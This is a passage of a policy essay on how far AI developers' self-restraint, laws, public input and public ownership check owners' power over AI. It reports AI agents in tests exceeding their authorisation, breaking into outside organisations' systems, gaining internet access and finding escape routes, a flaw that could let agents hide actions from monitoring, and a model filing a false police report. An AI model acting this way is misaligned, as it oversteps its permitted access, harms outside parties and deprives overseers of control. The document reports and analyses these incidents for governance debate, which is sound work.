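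OpenAI made a similar decision in September, abandoning plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by shelving a model it had paid to train, though it has not disclosed how large the sacrifice was. But the model's fault was one of direct alignment, because it exceeded its instructions. Businesses do not want such an agent, and a company that sold one could lose customers and face lawsuits, so a purely self-interested owner might have made the same decision. A stronger test of self-restraint would be whether a developer shelves a model that does exactly what its customers want and harms only other people.

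### Pauses after agents broke into outside systems

Owners can restrain an AI system only if they know what it is doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

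*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August.

Another pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company then had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

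Outside checks on the repairs were incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities in October, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

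On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

These pauses interrupted work that the companies consider essential, and no law required them. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, so OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September risked little of its lead over open-weight developers. Both companies were also protecting themselves, because a developer whose agents break into other firms may have to pay damages and may lose its customers' trust. In terms of the earlier example of private gain and public harm, the owner already bore a large share of the harm.

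The companies also set their own terms for restarting. OpenAI decided which work to stop and when its repairs were good enough, without needing an independent body's approval. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI will stop work over a known fault than that it will wait until outsiders are satisfied before resuming.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a harder test of its motives, because the people at risk were mostly not its customers. In November 2024, the company began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But it resisted letting the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and negotiations broke down in February 2026. The US government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to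 national security".

The contract's full value would be little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was potentially much more costly because it could drive away other government suppliers that used Claude. Anthropic accepted that risk rather than agree to the Pentagon's terms. Its stand may have pleased employees and some customers, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that being worth a conflict with the government.

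The restraint was also narrow. Anthropic had objected to two uses of its models but had otherwise chosen to work with the armed forces. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, questioned how the Palantir partnership fitted Anthropic's mission, given that Palantir's software helps the military select targets.

The refusal also left the Pentagon free to find another supplier. Soon after the negotiations broke down, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. The public's protection then depended on the terms OpenAI had agreed to and whether anyone could enforce them. When several companies can supply the same capability, one company's refusal protects other people only if the others also refuse or if the refusal changes what the buyer asks for.

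### Collective promises

An agreement among developers could solve this problem, because no developer would lose ground to a rival by keeping it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He described Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly fast.

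Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Accepting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and convenience, whereas a developer that slows down could lose the race. The developers had expressed support for slowing down but had not agreed on a speed, a test for exceeding it or a penalty.

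Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company will not pace the frontier by itself. In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. But the promise Amodei made on the day of the listing did not depend on rivals also pacing themselves. He said that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

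Taken literally, the speech goes further than the February policy, which makes a pause depend on Anthropic's lead. Nobody can compel the company to follow the speech instead of the policy. So far there is no sign of a slower pace. A METR assessment from November 2026, cited by NPR, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate. Developers can still test carefully when progress is rapid, but they have less time for tests that cannot be hurried.

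Altman described the rivalry that month as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for more caution. If he is right that developers cannot clearly see what their rivals are doing, a promise to slow down will be harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

#### The White House Accord

The US government has preferred companies' promises to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

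In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models, secure them and report their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided eight commitments into specific actions and credited companies for the actions they had publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

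The method measures disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it receives no credit. Firms have good reason to be quiet about security. A high score can also reflect good publicity more than good practice. Still, the public has little reason to rely on a commitment that outsiders cannot check, and the wide spread of scores suggests that companies did not behave alike after signing the same text. External auditing under the new accord could improve on this if auditors publish what they find and companies cannot choose lenient auditors.

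### Restraint written into a model

Anthropic has also tried to build restraint into Claude. In its guidance for the model, which it calls a constitution, it instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Its concern, also raised in *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious soldier or employee might.

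Claude has to judge for itself whether a way of gaining power is legitimate. Anthropic suggests asking whether someone gained power by fair means, such as winning an election or building a better product, or by fraud and coercion. It also matters whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy. Claude should not treat the ordinary pursuit of advantage in politics and business as a coup. But Anthropic absolutely forbids Claude to assist any attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control.

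Unlike a trust or a written pledge, this form of restraint could work at the moment someone makes a request. An employee who wanted to misuse Claude in secret would have to get past the model as well as colleagues. The xAI incidents, which the company blamed on unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, show why that could be useful.

Claude's constitution offers much less protection against Anthropic as a whole, because Anthropic writes it and trains the model. The company asks Claude not to deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it, even when Claude refuses to take part in something. This is a sensible precaution, since training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. But it also means that if the company set out to abuse its position by training a more compliant version, Claude should not sabotage the attempt. Anthropic also says that the constitution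 covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

A written instruction does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic wanted its models to avoid harming outsiders, but they still broke into other organisations during tests. No public case has tested whether Claude would refuse a serious and well-disguised request from its own developer.

### Restraint and competition

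The main evidence for taking owners' restraint seriously is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon and the models that developers withheld. Anthropic risked a conflict with its own government to prevent uses that would mostly have harmed people who were not its customers. That is hard to explain if companies give up nothing for outsiders.

The opposing case is that restraint usually came after something had gone wrong, and that developers weakened their promises as competition grew. OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its scaling policy before the year's incidents began, and it supports slowing the industry only if others join in. Incidents make companies look more reactive than they are, because nobody reports the accidents that precautions prevented. But that bias cannot explain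 the removal of the commitment, which Anthropic made deliberately and in public.

The evidence fits a position between the two cases better than it fits either one. Developers accepted sacrifices that were limited in time or size, especially when the danger also threatened them. They were much less willing to commit to an open-ended sacrifice that a rival might not share. The record supports the view that the public depends on owners' restraint at certain moments, since nobody else could have held back Mythos or stopped OpenAI's training runs. It also suggests that restraint will be least dependable in a close race, or when a profitable system harms only outsiders.

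| Case | Promise or rule | Pressure | Decision | Known cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation | Non-profit control of the business | Investors' demand for ordinary shares | Kept control, removed the cap on returns | Undisclosed | Foundation's board and two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's 2026 listing | Independent trust to elect a majority of directors | Investors and compute bills | Kept the trust, with shared control of the deciding seat | Less influence for outside investors | Trustees, unless founders and voting shareholders dissolve the trust |
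| Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Competitors | Dropped the pledge in February 2026 | None, as it gave up the pledge | Anthropic only |
| Claude Mythos | Safeguards to match dangerous capabilities | Sales and a close rival | Restricted access from April 2026 | Lost sales, undisclosed | Anthropic only |
| OpenAI's August pause | Safeguards before further scaling | Race with rivals | Paused some training for two weeks and the largest run until 28 August | Lost training time | OpenAI only |
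| OpenAI's September pause | Resume only with better safeguards | Race with rivals | Paused for 11 days, then resumed | Lost training time | OpenAI only; evaluators had not verified its fixes |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Safeguards to match dangerous capabilities | Race with rivals | Suspended riskier training for several weeks | Lost training time | Anthropic only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release only if tests are satisfactory | Planned October launch | Shelved the release | Lost sales, undisclosed | OpenAI's management and its foundation's safety committee |
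| Pentagon dispute | No autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | US government | Refused | Contract worth up to $200 million and a "supply chain risk" label | Anthropic only |
| Pacing the frontier | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | Rivals and new shareholders | Committed to evaluators, made no binding agreement on pace | Some loss of secrecy | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, auditor and board committee | Public concern after the incidents | Six companies signed | Unknown | Nobody in court |
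| Claude's constitution | Refuse illegitimate power grabs, including Anthropic's | No known public test | Trained into general-access models | Unknown | Claude, as long as Anthropic keeps the rule |

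## Constraints from law, public input and public ownership

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. Legislatures can create that power, developers can let members of the public help write a model's rules, and governments can build their own models and data centres. These approaches differ in which decisions the owner loses and who makes them instead.

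### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document each model, inform businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the model for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. These further duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights.

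The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's third-quarter sales continued at the same rate for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, and losing access to the European market could cost even more.

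The Commission's AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent questions about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models, and a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. These requests are legally binding, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

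After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the Commission sent both companies further questions. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined either company.

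A formal case would probably depend on whether the Act applies to models in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act's wording gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use.

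Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, see a wider flaw in such laws. Lawmakers borrowed much of the AI Act from product-safety rules, which focus on the moment a product reaches the market. By then the developer has made the main design choices. The break-ins also show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it.

Regulators also depend on the companies for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A duty to report therefore helps only if developers monitor their agents closely enough to detect incidents. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic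 Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats such information gaps as a source of misalignment separate from any conflict of goals.

### American state laws

California, Illinois and New York have each passed a law aimed at frontier developers. California's law, the first of the three, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those that earn over $500 million a year.

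| Law | Main duties on the largest developers | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with extra time for older models |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | In force |
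| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |

California law lets each developer decide what its safety framework says. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty, but it may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

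The penalties can also be small. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which Anthropic's sales brought in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that skipping a test saves $100 million and carries a one-in-four chance of the maximum penalty for a single violation. For a company of Anthropic's size, the expected penalty is $250,000 in California and about $500 million in the EU. Only the European penalty would deter an owner motivated purely by money.

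EU and Californian rules both use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny, but a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 already falls below the EU threshold, though the Commission can designate such a model individually. Epoch AI also puts GPT-5 below California's threshold, but that estimate is speculative.

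### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so the main federal investigation relies on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

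Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. One incident behind the investigation was a false homicide report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. By early November the FTC had not taken formal action against either company or accused them of breaking the law.

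The investigation is unfinished, but Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said logs showed that the systems had followed instructions rather than acted on their own. If he is right, it is harder for a company to blame an unpredictable machine.

The FTC asked for marketing material and privacy policies as well as documents about incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This could matter because a company that tells customers it takes a precaution and then skips it may have deceived them. Consumer law can therefore give some force to voluntary promises that nobody could otherwise enforce, though companies may respond by promising less.

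Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, also under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Cases like these can help users, but they offer less to people who are harmed by a model and have never dealt with the company.

### Harms that the laws leave to owners

Laws on frontier AI concentrate on disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dangers it lists are a model helping with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping human control. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and some deception of the developer also counts. The break-in at Hugging Face injured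 nobody, and it is debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

The EU's rules go further, with a code of practice for systemic-risk models that covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta refused. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes the largest platforms assess their effects on public debate and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. So Mark, the owner of the polarising recommender in Korinek and Balwit's example, would have legal duties in Europe that he would not have under the American frontier laws. However, the alternative feed would protect only the users who switched to it, as on Twitter.

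Much else remains up to the owner. No frontier law governs how warmly a developer's chatbot describes the owner's critics, or limits how many workers its products may displace. These choices can affect millions of people without producing an "incident".

### Developers' lobbying

Companies subject to AI laws also help shape them. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the state, though legislators may have had other reasons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

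The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. It claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on its own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The association's president, Matt Schruers, makes a stronger argument when he points to conflicts between state laws. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

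The White House has also worked against state rules. In February 2026 it told Utah's senate leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Developers lobby for different rules. Anthropic endorsed California's law before it passed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter guardrails on 30 November 2026. The race models suggest a selfish reason, since a rule that binds every rival lets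 a company be careful without falling behind. But a national law could also replace stricter state laws, so a company's general support for regulation is weak evidence of which rules it would accept.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would have barred states, as introduced in July 2026, from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed allowing state laws that are more protective. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

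Industry has also lost some of these fights. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the trade association had asked him to veto it. In an exit poll at the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Voters still have the leverage that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts AI will erode.

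### Letting the public write the rules

Some developers have asked the public what a model should do within the limits set by law. The best-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements with support across the groups. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes.

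Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "public constitution" and trained a small model to follow it, then trained a second model on the company's own constitution for comparison. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

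The public's model showed less social bias than the comparison model and did equally well on tests of ability, so public input did not make it less useful, at least at this scale. But the method mostly left disagreements out of the constitution. For example, participants proposed opposing rules on whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and a rule that only one camp liked could not be included. The resulting constitution resembles the short list of agreed rankings in Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment.

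Anthropic's staff wrote the first statements, removed unsuitable ones, set how much agreement a statement needed and edited the final text. The company did not adopt the public constitution for its commercial models, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment exercise, in which the company surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec where the public disagreed with it, but rejected other proposals, including tailored political content and erotica, because of the risks. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica after all, a plan the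 company later postponed. OpenAI remained free after the survey to change its policy in either direction.

Overruling participants on tailored political content may have protected the public. People who want a chatbot to write such content would use it to persuade others, so a survey of users' preferences can miss its effects on those other people.

Neither exercise let participants decide whether to release a model, how to pay for it or how fast to build the next one, which are the decisions where an owner has the most money at stake. Public input has so far influenced how models answer, and only as far as their owners allowed.

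### Publicly owned models and computers

A government that builds its own model does not need to persuade a private owner. Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is one of the most ambitious examples. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published its training data, code and parameters, so outsiders can check how the model came to behave as it does. They also left out of the training data pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them, even if the pages had been copied before the request.

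The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of thumb, this took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, but slightly more than its estimate for Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model released four months later. On a set of general language tests, the base version of Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier.

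A shortage of compute only partly explains why Apertus trailed the frontier. Moonshot AI got much better results from a similar amount of compute, probably through a more efficient design, more experiments and more reinforcement learning. A public project needs money for all of these, and to hire researchers whom private companies also want.

Public computers are also small compared with those of the leading AI companies. Researchers can apply to use Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, without paying commercial rates. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. OpenAI was using roughly 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, about what Anthropic pays in a week for Colossus 1 and its share of a second site. The government plans to expand Britain's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. A machine twenty times the size of Isambard-AI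 would have about 6% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Such a machine cannot compete in training the most capable models, but it can run them once someone publishes the weights. About fifteen of Isambard-AI's chips would have enough memory to hold Kimi K3's parameters. A public body could then offer a strong model without advertising or engagement targets, and researchers could examine it without the developer's permission. The public would depend less on companies that sell access to models, but would still depend on developers to publish weights.

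Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that the public decides how a model behaves. Researchers chose how Apertus should respond to contested questions, using a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. The researchers answer to public institutions rather than shareholders, but Swiss voters did not write the charter.

### When the outside authority is a government

Power taken from owners goes to someone else, and a government may use it for its own ends. China is the clearest example. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions meant to be refused and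 no more than 5% of those meant to be answered. Laukkonen and colleagues note that researchers have built benchmarks to help developers comply.

These rules may help explain why Chinese models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians lower in the comparison by Buyl and colleagues. An owner in China who gave the public an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests would be breaking the law, so in this case the law prevents even a willing owner from serving broad interests.

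Yet China also regulates some harms that American frontier AI laws do not cover. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users turn off personalised recommendations and require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns orders. The state can protect people whom the owner would neglect because it can overrule the owner, but it also uses that power to censor. How well that power is checked depends on whether citizens can vote officials out, challenge them in court and criticise them in the press.

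Democracies have a milder form of the problem. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic defended limits that protected outsiders, and the US government tried to remove those limits.

### The case for many centres of control

*Positive Alignment* offers an alternative to trusting either owners or a single government. Its authors, writing in a personal capacity, come from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that reasonable communities will continue to disagree about what a good life is, and that knowledge of what helps people is local and constantly changing, so nobody can write it all down in advance as a training target. They conclude that any central body that tries, whether a company or a state, will end up imposing its own view.

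They therefore want to divide authority among many overlapping bodies, which political scientists call a polycentric arrangement. Developers would supply capable base models that others can adjust. Schools, professions, towns and online communities would add their own rules, and people could switch between sets of rules. For example, a parent might buy a package of values for home schooling from an educational charity. Governments would define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check that these are met, while other organisations would audit the models and settle disputes.

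Some evidence suggests that central control narrows the range of views that models express. Laukkonen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of opinion among real people. One proposed design, Modular Pluralism, connects a general model to several small ones that each represent a community. Developers can add a small model for a new community without retraining the main one.

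The proposal has practical weaknesses. Whoever owns the base model decides how far others may adjust it, and can change the terms or withdraw the service. Open weights avoid this, but only as long as companies keep publishing them. Private regulators may compete for clients by being lenient, unless the government revokes the licences of lenient ones.

A deeper difficulty is that choice among many sets of rules helps the people who choose but does not protect outsiders, such as a minority whom a community's model disparages or the targets of a cyberattack that a loosely governed model carries out. If a hundred bodies can each approve a dangerous use, the most permissive one determines how much danger everyone faces. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some central direction is tolerable for safety, though not for ideas of the good life. Many bodies could then decide how a model teaches, advises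 or argues, while a common minimum standard covers weapons, hacking and escape from control. Somebody would still have to write that standard and enforce it against the owners of the largest models, which no government had done by December 2026.

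## Whether ownership is central to the control problem

In posts on 14 September 2026, Sam Altman wrote that progress in AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI or if power became too concentrated. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes his warning that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Altman listed loss of control and concentration of power as separate dangers, but according to the fourth proposition, owners' incentives are an important cause of both.

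The argument for that proposition considers two cases:

1. Direct alignment succeeds, so AI systems do what their operators want. Their capability then serves whoever gives the orders, and other people depend on what that person chooses to do.
2. Direct alignment remains unsolved. Developers then decide how much money, compute and time to spend on it before building something more capable, and their incentives shape that decision.

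One of these cases must hold, so owners' incentives have some influence either way. But many other things influence whether people can control AI. The argument that incentives are central therefore has to establish that they make a large difference in each case.

### When AI follows orders

Developers have a commercial reason to build obedient systems, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is a forum essay about superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Its abstract says it is fairly likely that the first AGI systems will follow instructions or intentions rather than a fixed set of values, and that one person or a small group will therefore gain control of superintelligence.

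Obedient AI gives its owner power over the public only if other people cannot restrain the owner. *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay signed by Dean, warns, as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that AI could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Dean, writing in a personal capacity, considers this kind of risk the largest and most serious in the long run. That view is notable because Dean works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, and OpenAI could itself become too powerful.

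The first case therefore also depends on the premise that the public has lost its other forms of leverage. In 2026 the public still had leverage through voters, courts, customers and employees who could refuse to cooperate. AI may weaken this leverage, but nobody has yet observed it disappearing.

The case also covers harms of very different sizes. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses its term only for cases where a small group gains enough power to severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched. Mark's recommender harms the public but does not meet this definition, because Mark cannot use it to rule anyone and a legislature could still ban it. There is good evidence that owners' incentives cause harms like the recommender's, but the evidence that they could lead to permanent rule by a few people consists of models, historical comparisons and expert judgement.

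A benevolent owner might be less dangerous. The forum essay on concentrated power is "guardedly optimistic" about this, because people tend to improve under good circumstances, and near-perfect power and knowledge would be the best circumstances. An owner without rivals would also have no race to win and no reason to fear other people's prosperity.

However, the essay's optimism depends on how someone would behave in a position that nobody has ever held. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to the record of tyranny and atrocities under unchecked rulers. It also predicts that people with such power would use AI to secure it. If the optimistic view is wrong, the public might have no way to correct the mistake. Even a kind ruler may not adapt as society's preferences change, which is the problem Korinek and Balwit raise.

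### How much difference effort makes

The second case relies on the claim that competition leads owners to spend too little on alignment. The economist Kaushik Basu makes this argument in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*. He says AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and together they produce the worst outcome for everyone. He adds that coordination between companies may not be enough, because American restraint could let China surge ahead.

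The race models support the first half of this claim, with exceptions. The argument also needs extra effort to improve the chance of success, and this depends on how hard alignment is. The following figures are invented to show the pattern:

| Difficulty of alignment | Chance of success with little effort | Chance of success with great effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
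| Hard but solvable | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Beyond present methods | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

Owners' spending on safety is decisive only if alignment is difficult but achievable with present methods. Even careless owners will usually succeed if alignment is easy. If it is beyond present methods, taking care will usually not be enough, and the outcome depends on whether anyone builds the system at all.

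The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that some failures belong in the first or second row, since a modest amount of automated research repaired all ten they tested. But the researchers could define and measure those failures in advance, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that is better than its overseers at judging what it has done.

Governments and universities, as well as owners, fund alignment research. But a developer decides who can study its most capable model before release and for how long, and outside funding cannot easily replace that access or time.

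### When nobody can steer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that the bottom row describes the real situation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system does well on its tasks, and nobody understands in detail what those numbers do.

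A system trained in this way may pursue aims that produced good behaviour in training but produce different behaviour once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, and then invented sweeteners that provide almost none.

They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would kill people even if it did not hate them, because it would take the energy and materials they need to live and use them for its own purposes. The owner, whether generous or greedy, would die along with everyone else. If they are right, it is premature to argue about whose interests AI should serve, because nobody can reliably make it serve anyone's.

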